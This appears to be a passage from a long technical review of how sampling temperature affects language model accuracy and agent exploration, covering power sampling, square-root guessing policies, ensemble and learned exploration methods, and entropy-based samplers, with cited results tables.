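The most important difference between annealing and text sampling is that text sampling has no acceptance test. In annealing, temperature controls how often the program rejects a change that makes the solution worse. Even at T = 1.5, it rejects about 86% of the moves that would worsen the objective by 3. A text sampler uses temperature to draw each token and keeps every token it draws, so lowering the temperature afterwards does not remove the tokens drawn at the high setting.

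A developer can supply some of the missing parts. The software can easily discard a draft before sending it, so the trial moves can be reversible, although many of an agent's actions in the outside world are not. The developer can also use a draft's negative log probability as the cost function, which gives likely drafts low values and unlikely ones high values. But those probabilities are least reliable on novel inputs, whereas a chip designer can always count the signals directly.

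### Flattening tokens and flattening answers

The analogy with annealing holds for a single token, because softmax sampling draws the token directly from the kind of distribution that Metropolis and colleagues could reach only after many moves. It does not hold for a whole answer, because applying a temperature to each token in turn is different from applying it to the distribution over complete answers.

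Let p(x) be the probability of a whole answer x at T = 1. A temperature on whole answers gives

p(x)^(1/T) / Z

where Z is a single constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Token-by-token temperature gives

p(x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

with a separate constant for each position. Each of these constants depends on the text written so far. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, the two distributions are equal only if the product of the constants is the same for every answer, which is rarely true.

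Suppose a model gives the same reply, starting with "Yes", half the time. The other half of the time, it starts with "Well" and continues with one of 100 equally likely sentences. Token-by-token temperature leaves both openings at 50% at any setting. A temperature of 2 on whole answers reduces "Yes" to about 9%, because each of the 100 unlikely replies gains relative to the one likely reply. A temperature of 0.5 on whole answers raises "Yes" to 99%. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that to reproduce whole-answer temperature, a sampler would have to account for what is likely to follow each token before choosing it. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls the token-by-token method "myopic" for this reason.

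Raising the token temperature can make whole answers less varied. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that a higher temperature increases the entropy of a single choice, but they challenge the common claim that it makes a language model's text more diverse. Suppose a user asks a model to name a character. With probability 0.9 the model starts a sentence that ends in one of 100 equally likely names, and with probability 0.1 it gives a stock reply. The entropy over whole replies is about 4.47 nats. At T = 2 the stock reply's share rises to 25%, so in this example a system that raised the temperature to avoid stock replies would produce more of them. The names remain equally likely, and the entropy falls to about 4.02 nats.

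### Adding an acceptance step

Since 2025, several research groups have built samplers for language models that do have an acceptance test. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduces power sampling, which uses a later version of the Metropolis rule to sample from p(x)^α, the distribution over whole answers with every probability raised to the power α. The paper's main setting is α = 4, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25. This sharpens the distribution over answers, which is the opposite of what raising output randomness would do.

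Their program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from that position onward, and decides whether to keep the new version. If x is the current draft and x′ the new one, it accepts the new one with probability

min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)])

Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current draft is x. The q terms correct for differences in how likely each rewrite is to be proposed. Metropolis and colleagues didn't need them because their moves were equally likely in both directions. The program does this ten times per block before moving to the next.

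The table gives the share of problems that two small models solved on the first try. MATH500 contains competition mathematics, HumanEval contains programming tasks, and GPQA contains difficult science questions. The last column is for versions of the models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | T = 0.25 per token | Power sampling | GRPO |
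|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Power sampling beats ordinary sampling in every row, but in most rows more than half of the gain comes from lowering the token temperature, which requires no acceptance test. On mathematics with the Qwen model, the lower temperature adds 19.4 percentage points and power sampling adds another 5.8. Karan and Du estimate that their method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500.

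This method still uses randomness to generate drafts, which it then tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general requests such as film reviews, Karan and Du got better results by drawing the proposed rewrites at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 0.25. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, to decide where to rewrite. Its sampler skips low-entropy passages and concentrates its attempts around high-entropy positions. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 75.8% on MATH500, 62.2% on HumanEval and 42.4% on GPQA, and ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original method. This is closer to the proposal than Karan and Du's method, which picks positions at random, because the model's uncertainty triggers extra attempts. However, the sampler still tests the attempts before it keeps one.

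Other versions develop several drafts side by side instead of making a sequence of rewrites. *Power-SMC* (2026) draws the drafts' tokens at a low temperature and corrects the result by weighting and resampling the drafts. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a similar approach, with a small Llama model proposing text for a larger one, and reports first-try accuracy 10% higher than the larger model's usual result.

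All these samplers score a draft by the probability the model assigns it, so they can favour a wrong answer even if the sampling works perfectly. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026), which analyses how power sampling can fail, therefore separates the ideal distribution from the error in approximating it. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time, spread evenly over 60 different wordings, and gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, always in the same words. Ordinary sampling is right 60% of the time. At α = 4, the ideal power distribution puts more than 99.99% of its probability on the wrong answer, because each wording of the correct answer started with a probability of only 1%. More rewriting steps would only bring the sampler closer to that distribution. To reject the wrong answer, the system needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's own probabilities, such as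 running a program or looking up a fact.

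## When random actions help an agent in an unfamiliar environment

An agent in an unfamiliar environment can get stuck repeating an action that doesn't work, and choosing actions at random can free it. There is a mathematical result on how random the choices should be for an agent that can try again without serious consequences but can't remember what it has already tried. Agents that keep track of failed actions, or that have learned how to explore, do better than agents that act at random.

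### Why a best guess can fail forever

Rahme (2022) explains in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* why trained agents tend to act deterministically, picking the same action whenever the situation is the same. If an agent knows how its environment works and can see everything relevant about its situation, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with rewards, usually looks for such a policy in the training environments, but that policy can fail badly in an environment the agent doesn't fully know.

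Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, built a simple guessing task to show this. An agent sees a picture of a clothing item and picks one of ten labels. If it is wrong, it loses one point and sees the same picture again, until it answers correctly or has made 20 guesses. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, and tested it on new pictures. It either named the right label immediately or repeated the same wrong label at every step.

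Two other versions did as well as the DQN agent on the training pictures and better on the new ones. One made the same first guess, then guessed at random. The other tried the labels from most to least likely, without repeating any.

The DQN agent repeats itself because its input never changes. It sees the whole picture but doesn't know the exact rule that connects pictures to labels, so part of its situation is hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call their model of this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a standard model for decisions in which the agent can't see everything that matters.

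In an epistemic POMDP, the agent's training is consistent with many possible environments, and a posterior distribution gives the probability of each one. Each episode takes place entirely in one environment drawn at random from this distribution, and the agent is never told which one it is. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the agent's beliefs before training were correct, a policy's average score in this model equals its expected score in the real environment, so the best policy for the model is also the best policy for deployment.

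That policy usually depends on what has happened so far, because each failure gives the agent information about which environment it is in. It may also gather information before acting. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, or it can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so standard training favours the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, the better strategy is to look through the windows, which involves no randomness.

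### The square-root policy

An agent with a memoryless policy chooses each action from the current input alone, so in the guessing task it can't rule out labels that have already failed. Ghosh and colleagues worked out how such an agent should guess.

Let p(y) be the posterior probability that label y is correct, and let π(y) be the probability that the agent guesses y at each step. If y is correct, the agent makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average before it guesses y. Averaging over the labels gives

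expected wrong guesses = Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1

The agent wants to make this as small as possible, while its guessing probabilities still add up to one. Moving a little probability to label y reduces the sum at a rate of p(y)/π(y)². At the best policy this rate is the same for every label, since otherwise the agent could do better by moving probability from one label to another. It follows that π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y):

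π(y) = √p(y) / Σ √p(y′)

where the sum runs over all the labels y′. This is the temperature formula with T = 2. An agent whose probabilities match the posterior can therefore follow the best memoryless policy by sampling at a temperature of 2.

Suppose two labels are possible, with probabilities 0.64 and 0.36. The agent guesses in proportion to their square roots, 0.8 and 0.6, so it guesses the first label about 57% of the time and the second about 43%. The table compares this policy with three others.

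| Policy | Right on the first try | Right within two tries | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier label | 64% | 64% | No finite average |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 54% | 77% | 1 |
| Square root (T = 2) | 52% | 76% | 0.96 |
| Elimination | 64% | 100% | 0.36 |

An agent that repeats a fixed guess never recovers in the 36% of cases where the guess is wrong. An agent that uses square-root sampling always recovers eventually, which is the best argument for adding randomness. But the agent needs at least a second try to benefit. With one attempt and no feedback, the fixed guess is right 64% of the time and square-root sampling only about 52%. Ghosh and colleagues' formula gives the fixed guess when only the first attempt counts, as with a chatbot that sends a single reply.

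The advantage of a temperature of 2 over a temperature of 1 grows with the number of labels. At T = 1, the average number of wrong guesses is always one less than the number of labels, however confident the agent is, because an unlikely label takes a long time to come up when it is correct. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, an agent averages 2 wrong guesses at T = 1, 0.82 at T = 2, and only 0.11 by elimination.

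The square-root result assumes that the agent's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the true probabilities are still 0.64 and 0.36, but an overconfident agent assigns 0.99 and 0.01. It makes about 36 wrong guesses on average at T = 1 and about 3.6 at T = 2. Its best temperature is about 16, which brings the average back to 0.96. The case for raising the temperature is therefore strongest when an agent is confidently wrong, but the best temperature depends on how overconfident the agent is, which the designer may not know in a new environment.

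The guessing task also stops as soon as the agent guesses right. Without that stopping signal, a memoryless agent would abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones, and square-root sampling would be right on about 52% of its guesses no matter how long it continued.

### Randomness in the wrong places

Ghosh and colleagues warn that choosing actions at random without accounting for what the agent doesn't know can perform arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy. Their proof uses a maze that branches left or right at every level. The exit is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right, and an agent that reaches any other endpoint returns to the start.

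Suppose the maze has ten levels. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the first junction and then keeps going in the same direction, which finds the exit on half of its passes. If the agent also has a 10% chance of taking a wrong turn at each of the nine later junctions, it finds the exit on only about 19% of passes, and if it chooses at random everywhere, on about 0.1%. A deterministic policy also fails, because it finds the exit every time if it always goes the right way but never if it doesn't.

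This supports using a trigger. The agent lacks knowledge only at the first junction, so a trigger that fired only there would let it reproduce the best policy. Raising the temperature for the whole episode also adds mistakes at the nine junctions where the agent knows what to do.

Ghosh and colleagues also construct cases where an agent shouldn't choose any of the actions that look best. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in environment A or B. One action gains 1 point per step in A and loses 2 in B, another does the reverse, and staying put always scores 0. A memoryless agent that picks only between the first two actions loses half a point per step on average, whatever mixture it uses, so it should stay put. Yet an agent trained to score well in either environment would learn to avoid staying put, and adding a little randomness to its choices would not make staying put its usual action.

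In another example from the same paper, acting at random beats a policy that is optimal in nearly every possible environment. Suppose an action gains 1 point per step in 99% of environments and loses 200 points per step in the rest. Always taking it loses 1.01 points per step on average. An agent that takes it half the time and otherwise does nothing loses half as much, but only because it takes the dangerous action less often, and an agent that always does nothing loses no points.

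### LEEP and ensemble disagreement

LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP) is Ghosh and colleagues' practical method for matching an agent's randomness to its uncertainty. It trains four policies, each on a different random selection of the training levels, and combines them into one. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to one. During training, LEEP penalizes each policy for straying far from the combined one.

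For example, if all four policies give "left" 90% and "right" 10%, so does the combined policy. If one of them gives "right" 90% instead, the combined policy gives each action 50%. LEEP is therefore more random where its policies disagree. A temperature of 2 would change a 90/10 split to 75/25 even where all four policies agreed.

Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on four games from Procgen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates. Agents trained on 200 levels and were then tested on levels they may never have seen. LEEP scored higher than PPO on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO ended up worse on test mazes than the random policy it had started from, but LEEP did not.

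### ExpGen and learned exploration

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) kept the ensemble but replaced random actions with learned exploration. Its method, ExpGen, trains one policy solely to explore. This policy has a memory and earns more reward the more the current screen differs from earlier screens in the same episode, so it learns to cover as much of a level as possible. In Maze, it visits every place it can reach except the goal, which would end the episode.

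Exploration carried over to new levels much better than goal-seeking. On Maze, the exploration policy's score fell by 1.7% from training to test levels, compared with 38.8% for a policy trained to reach the goal. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an agent can memorise the specific behaviour that earns the goal's reward in each level, while exploration is too varied to memorise easily.

ExpGen also trains ten policies to seek the game's ordinary reward. If enough of them choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the exploration policy takes over for a random number of steps to try to reach a place where enough of the ten agree again. The number is random so that the agent doesn't get stuck moving back and forth between two places.

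The table gives average scores after 25 million steps of training on 200 levels. The last two columns show how well PPO and LEEP did on the levels they trained on.

| Game | PPO, test | LEEP, test | ExpGen, test | PPO, training | LEEP, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 1.9 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
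| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 29.0 | 5.3 |

The results on Maze and Heist are the best evidence for exploring when uncertain. ExpGen solves 83% of the test mazes and 74% of the Heist levels. PPO's test score on Heist is below 3.5, the benchmark's figure for trivial play, so its training hurt its performance on new levels.

LEEP scored very low on Miner, BossFight and StarPilot even on the training levels, so it never learned to play these games well. Doubling the training to 50 million steps didn't help on Miner, where LEEP scored 1.9 on training levels and 0.8 on test levels. Its low test scores on these games are therefore not evidence that randomness at test time was harmful.

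To measure how much learned exploration adds, Zisselman and colleagues ran a separate comparison on Maze with an ensemble that took a random action whenever its members disagreed. The ensemble scored 6.2, while ExpGen scored 8.2 there and PPO scored 5.6. The ensemble therefore achieved less than a quarter of ExpGen's improvement over PPO, and some of that gain may have come from its members' votes rather than the random actions. An agent that moves at random in a maze often undoes its own steps, while ExpGen's exploration policy keeps track of where it has been.

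Exploration didn't help everywhere. ExpGen scored lower than PPO on Plunder (5.5 against 7.8) and Leaper (4.0 against 4.9). Zisselman and colleagues also tuned the number of policies that had to agree on an action separately for each game. The best setting was six out of ten for Maze and eight for Heist, but only one for StarPilot and four other games. Any action meets a threshold of one, so disagreement never triggered the exploration policy in those games. A designer can't tune this threshold for an environment that nobody has seen yet.

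Zisselman and colleagues caution that a wrong action can lead to disaster in some domains, and that an agent there should explore cautiously. They suggest, but did not test, adding a second ensemble that estimates how much better or worse each action is than the agent's usual behaviour, so that the agent can avoid actions it expects to be unsafe. A Procgen agent that dies starts another level, so these scores are not evidence about exploration where mistakes are permanent.

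### Exploration by language model agents

A language model agent can usually read a record of its earlier actions, so it could rule out actions it has already tried instead of guessing at random. Small models often fail to do this. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, counted how often Llama 3.1 8B repeated an action it had already tried in the same situation. It did so 612 times in a set of text-based cooking games called TextWorld, and only three of those repeats were followed by a new situation within the next three steps.

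One paper tested whether a higher temperature would help, first in a bandit task with five buttons. The best button paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, and the model had 500 turns. The paper then tested different temperatures in TextWorld. The table also includes DORA (the paper's own method) and a schedule that lowered the temperature from 2 to 0.

| Llama 3.1 8B | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T falling from 2 to 0 | DORA |
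|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on the best button | 10% | 13% | 67.5% | 70% | 70% |
| Expected payouts lost, of about 100 | 90 | 87 | 35 | 37 | 29 |
| TextWorld score, of 100 | 39 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

In the bandit task, the model at lower temperatures usually settled on a poor button early and never tried the best one in the second half of the run. A temperature of 1.5 prevented this failure, but in TextWorld the same temperature reduced the model's score to zero. Mistral Small 22B's TextWorld score also fell sharply, from 60 at T = 0 to 6 at T = 1.5. Qwen 2.5 7B's score fell less, from 28 to 22.

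In the bandit task, the model only has to name one of five buttons, while in TextWorld it has to write a command. Gurjar and colleagues found that higher temperatures produced more invalid or incoherent commands in TextWorld. Temperature also works on tokens, so it may change the wording without changing the action. For example, "take knife" and "take the knife" are the same move.

DORA randomises whole actions instead. When the model chooses to explore, it lists up to 20 candidate actions, and the software discards those already tried in the same situation. The software scores the rest by how probable their tokens are and how evenly that probability is spread, then samples one using a softmax with a temperature. In TextWorld, DORA reduced Llama's loops from 612 to 185, and the model escaped from 36 of them.

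The scoring was essential. When Gurjar and colleagues instead picked at random from the same kind of list, the model did worse than with no exploration method. Even with scoring, DORA raised Llama's score only from 0 to about 3 out of 100 in AlfWorld, a set of household tasks, and made no real difference in Jericho, a set of long adventure games, because better exploration couldn't make up for the model's weak reasoning.

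Other studies find that raising temperature does little to improve exploration. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. At higher temperatures, the models repeated fewer failed combinations but tried many more new ones that failed. Their performance improved moderately but stayed far from human behaviour. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) tested low, default and high temperatures in bandit tasks and found no systematic change in the models' exploration strategies. However, turning on Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking mode brought the rate at which it reduced exploration closer to the theoretical optimum.

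An agent can also explore before it has a task. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), various models spent up to 100 steps gathering information in an environment, and a fixed small model then used this information to attempt the tasks. When the exploration was ineffective, the small model could do worse than it did with no exploration. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) got better results by first training models to predict the effects of their own actions. For one small model, this raised the success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 25.6% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 59.8%.

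Finding something useful helps an agent only if the agent uses it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In 97.5% of attempts on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would give it the solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of attempts.

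Engländer and colleagues used another model to review the agents' reasoning in runs where they found a solution but didn't use it, and found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as a possible trap. More reasoning helped on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort, but it made almost no difference on AppWorld. Random actions might help an agent discover more, but these agents were already finding the solutions and failing to use them.

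ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games with no stated rules or goals, shows how quickly exploration by language models improved in 2026. Chollet (2026) reports that humans could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1% in March. ARC Prize's *arc agi 3 preview 30 day learnings* explains that random search was enough for some games in an earlier preview, and the organisers planned to make later games more resistant to it. The official score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a human needs, so long random searches lose points.

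Much of the progress came from better use of memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described giving GPT-5.6 Sol access to its earlier reasoning and compacting its history so that it could work for longer. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this method, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95%, up from 13% without it. These agents still had to try actions without knowing what would happen, but they used the results to correct their model of the game. Faisal (2026)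 reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by December with a special test setup.

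## Effects on correct answers: one sample compared with many

Raising the temperature rarely makes a model's single answer more accurate, and temperatures above about 1 make some models much less accurate. Raising it can help when the model answers the same question many times, if there is a way to pick out a correct answer.

### One answer to a familiar kind of question

In an early study, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models multiple-choice problems from standard benchmarks and found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

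More recent studies of that range mostly find small effects, with some exceptions. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. T = 0 gave the best accuracy in 60% of them, and a model's accuracy at its best and worst temperatures rarely differed by more than 3 percentage points. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst models was more than 70 points on documents of about 32,000 tokens.

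In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), six models attempted mechanical engineering tasks. Ministral-3 14B's success rate fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1, while two Gemma 4 models barely changed. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned before answering.

The proposal may well take the temperature above 1, where the losses can be much larger. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models of 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them, without truncation, on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MMLU-Pro (ten-option multiple-choice questions that need longer reasoning). Each figure comes from 50 questions answered three times, so differences of a few points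 mean little.

| Model | GSM8K, T = 0.7 | GSM8K, T = 1.3 | MMLU-Pro, T = 0.7 | MMLU-Pro, T = 1.0 | MMLU-Pro, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 47 | 48 | 38 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74 | 36 | 40 | 33 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81 | 72 | 61 | 59 | 33 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76 | 73 | 63 | 55 | 59 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92 | 89 | 63 | 65 | 60 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79 | 74 | 48 | 47 | 47 |

Six of the thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10. Size doesn't explain the difference, at least in this range. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, lost less than a point, while the newer and much larger Qwen3.5-9B lost 29. Training after the base model seems to matter. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but were trained differently afterwards, and Hermes-3-8B lost half as many points.

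La Rosa tested three models at temperatures up to 2, and all three, including Gemma-3-12B, scored zero on MMLU-Pro at 2. The memoryless agent that guessed labels for pictures of clothing did best at that temperature, but it made each guess in a single draw, whereas a language model makes hundreds of draws before it reaches its answer.

Most of the lost accuracy came from outputs that became incoherent. In the six fragile models, the share of outputs that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share that ended in a clear wrong answer did not rise. In two outputs that La Rosa reproduces, Llama-3.1-8B starts a sensible solution, then partway through begins producing unrelated words until the software cuts it off.

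This kind of failure is relatively easy to catch, because a program can detect that an output never reached an answer. The check doesn't require the right answer, so an operator could run it on unfamiliar inputs before allowing a higher temperature. It would still miss some errors. Among the answers that Hermes-3-8B completed at T = 1.3, accuracy was 16 points lower than with greedy decoding on the same questions, and for Mistral-7B it was 21 points lower.

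The evidence on models that reason at length is mixed. La Rosa's main tests had extended reasoning switched off. In a check with it switched on, using only 25 questions, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 56% at T = 0.7 to 46% at T = 1.3. That doesn't contradict the gain for gpt-oss-20b, which came from temperatures of 1 and below.

### Questions unlike the training data

None of these tests used inputs chosen for being unlike the training data, the kind that would trigger the increase in randomness. A few other studies come closer.

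*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked four recent open models 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the share of complete answers by less than half a percentage point for every model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, gave complete answers to 15.8% of the questions at temperature 0 and 16.0% at temperature 1. It had plenty of room to improve, but randomness can't supply facts the model never learned.

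*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) is closer to the situation of an agent in a new environment, because models had to work out how an unknown environment behaves by interacting with it. The paper compared T = 0 with T = 1 for two models and with T = 0.5 for a third, and concluded that temperature had only a slight effect. But individual results varied a lot. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy differed by 27 points between the two temperatures on one set of easy tasks, and by 13.5 points in the opposite direction on a set of hard ones. Large gaps in opposite directions look more like noise than a consistent effect of temperature.

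Two studies suggest that a model should be less random on tasks that don't suit it. *Navigating Pitfalls* (2025) tested whether models could spot common mistakes in machine learning code. No temperature was best throughout, but the models did worse at T = 1 than at lower temperatures on several mistakes they already struggled to spot. The paper suggests that added variability may make a struggling model less accurate.

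*Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, combining several answers to each question. The version with no finetuning did best at the lowest temperatures, the instruction-tuned version at higher ones, and the version finetuned on the task itself at the highest. A model hasn't been tuned for a novel task, so if this pattern holds more widely, the temperature should go down in novel conditions.

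These results are indirect because none of these temperature tests compares familiar and shifted versions of the same task, which is the comparison most needed to evaluate the proposal.

### Where a random token does damage

Troshin and colleagues measure how much harm a random choice does at each position in an answer, which they call sampling risk:

risk(x) = R(x) − E[R(x, v)]

Here x is the text so far, and R(x) is 1 if the model reaches the right final answer by continuing greedily from x, and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average of this score when the sampler first draws one token v at random and the model then continues greedily. The difference is the accuracy lost to that one random token.

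In the earlier distribution, tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If only A leads to the right answer, the risk is 0.10 at T = 1 and 0.30 at T = 2. If only B does, greedy decoding always fails, and the risk is −0.09 at T = 1 and −0.22 at T = 2. In that case, doubling the temperature more than doubles the chance of a right answer. The proposal depends on such cases being common enough under novel conditions to outweigh the others.

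Troshin and colleagues took 100 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved correctly with greedy decoding and examined the positions where the model was about to write a whole number. Sampling at some of these positions tended to produce wrong answers, and the riskier positions tended to have higher entropy. Any method that adds randomness where entropy is high would therefore tend to add it where sampling is more likely to cause errors.

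Their remedy, selective sampling, uses greedy decoding at risky positions and temperature sampling elsewhere. To measure the risk, they took problems that the model solved greedily and tested up to 300 positions in each solution. At each position they inserted each of the most probable next tokens in turn, let the model finish greedily, and checked the final answer. About 500 training problems were enough to teach a simple classifier to predict the risk from the model's activations.

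The table shows how well several samplers combined accuracy with variety over a range of temperatures. Each figure is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the variety of the correct answers, so higher is better. The EDT sampler sets the temperature from entropy.

| Sampler | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Minerva Prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| EDT | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
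| Min-p | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Selective sampling had little advantage over min-p at temperatures up to 0.5 and a larger one above that. It became less random as problems got harder, because it used greedy decoding more often.

The classifier can't predict when randomness would correct a wrong answer, because Troshin and colleagues trained it only on problems that greedy decoding got right. It also has to be trained separately for each model. A classifier trained on Minerva problems still beat min-p on GSM-Symbolic, but both are sets of maths problems, so this is little evidence of how it would perform on a new kind of task.

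### Samplers that follow the model's uncertainty

Zhang, Bao and Huang (2024), in *EDT*, set the temperature anew at each token from the entropy of the model's next-token distribution:

T = T₀ × 0.8^(θ/entropy)

The user chooses T₀ and θ. When entropy is close to zero, the exponent is very large, so the temperature is close to zero. As entropy rises, the temperature rises toward T₀ but never reaches it. With the suggested starting values of T₀ = 0.6 and θ = 0.1, an entropy of 0.06 nats gives a temperature of 0.41, an entropy of 0.36 gives 0.56, and an entropy of 0.77 gives 0.58.

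EDT adjusts temperature in the direction the proposal calls for, but mostly by lowering it when the model is confident. If the model is confidently wrong, this makes it even more likely to repeat the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model with high entropy is already unlikely to assign high probability to a good choice, so a higher temperature lets it explore without much loss of quality. Their argument is plausible for writing stories but much less so for calculations, where Troshin and colleagues found that high entropy often occurred with high risk.

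The tests of EDT don't settle this, because they measured the output's variety and its overlap with a reference text, not its correctness. The inputs were also familiar, because Zhang and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-13B on each dataset before testing it there. On a combined score for quality and variety, where lower is better, EDT scored 11.61 on summaries, against 12.19 for fixed temperatures. On one of the two question-answering sets, EDT did slightly worse, at 16.24 against 16.01.

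The program llama.cpp, which runs open models on users' own machines, has a similar option called dynamic temperature. According to *DynatempRange*, a guide to the setting from the software vendor Aspose, the option lowers the temperature below the user's chosen value when entropy is low and raises it above that value when entropy is high. The option is off by default, and the guide recommends leaving it off for purely factual tasks.

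There is also a theoretical argument for adjusting temperature, and it can favor the opposite change. In *Temperature Sampling is Entropy-Optimal*, Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues look for the most random way to write a text without making it too improbable according to the model. They prove that sampling at one fixed temperature is best if the sampler knows all the distributions in advance. When the distributions arrive one at a time, the temperature has to adjust to keep the text's average improbability within a limit.

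At T = 1, a token's average improbability, measured as its negative log probability, equals the entropy. A sampler working near that temperature therefore has to lower the temperature when the model becomes less certain, to stay within the limit. This method is meant to avoid repetition, and it counts text as reasonable if the text is probable under the model. It doesn't directly measure whether an answer is correct.

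Uncertainty can also control how many options a system compares instead of how random its choices are. Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, presented such a method, called EDEN, at the machine learning conference ICML. At each step it works out how many continuations to try:

number of branches = max(1, B × H/ln V)

H is the entropy, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and B is the maximum number of branches, which was five in the main tests. The software rounds the result to a whole number. EDEN takes the top token when the model is certain. Otherwise, it extends the text with each of several top tokens, keeps the partial answers with the highest total probability, and returns the highest-scoring complete answer.

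The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama-3.2-3B solved with EDEN, with greedy decoding, and with beam search, which always keeps several partial answers.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.5 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 4.9 |
| Min-p sampling | 72.3 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 4.3 |
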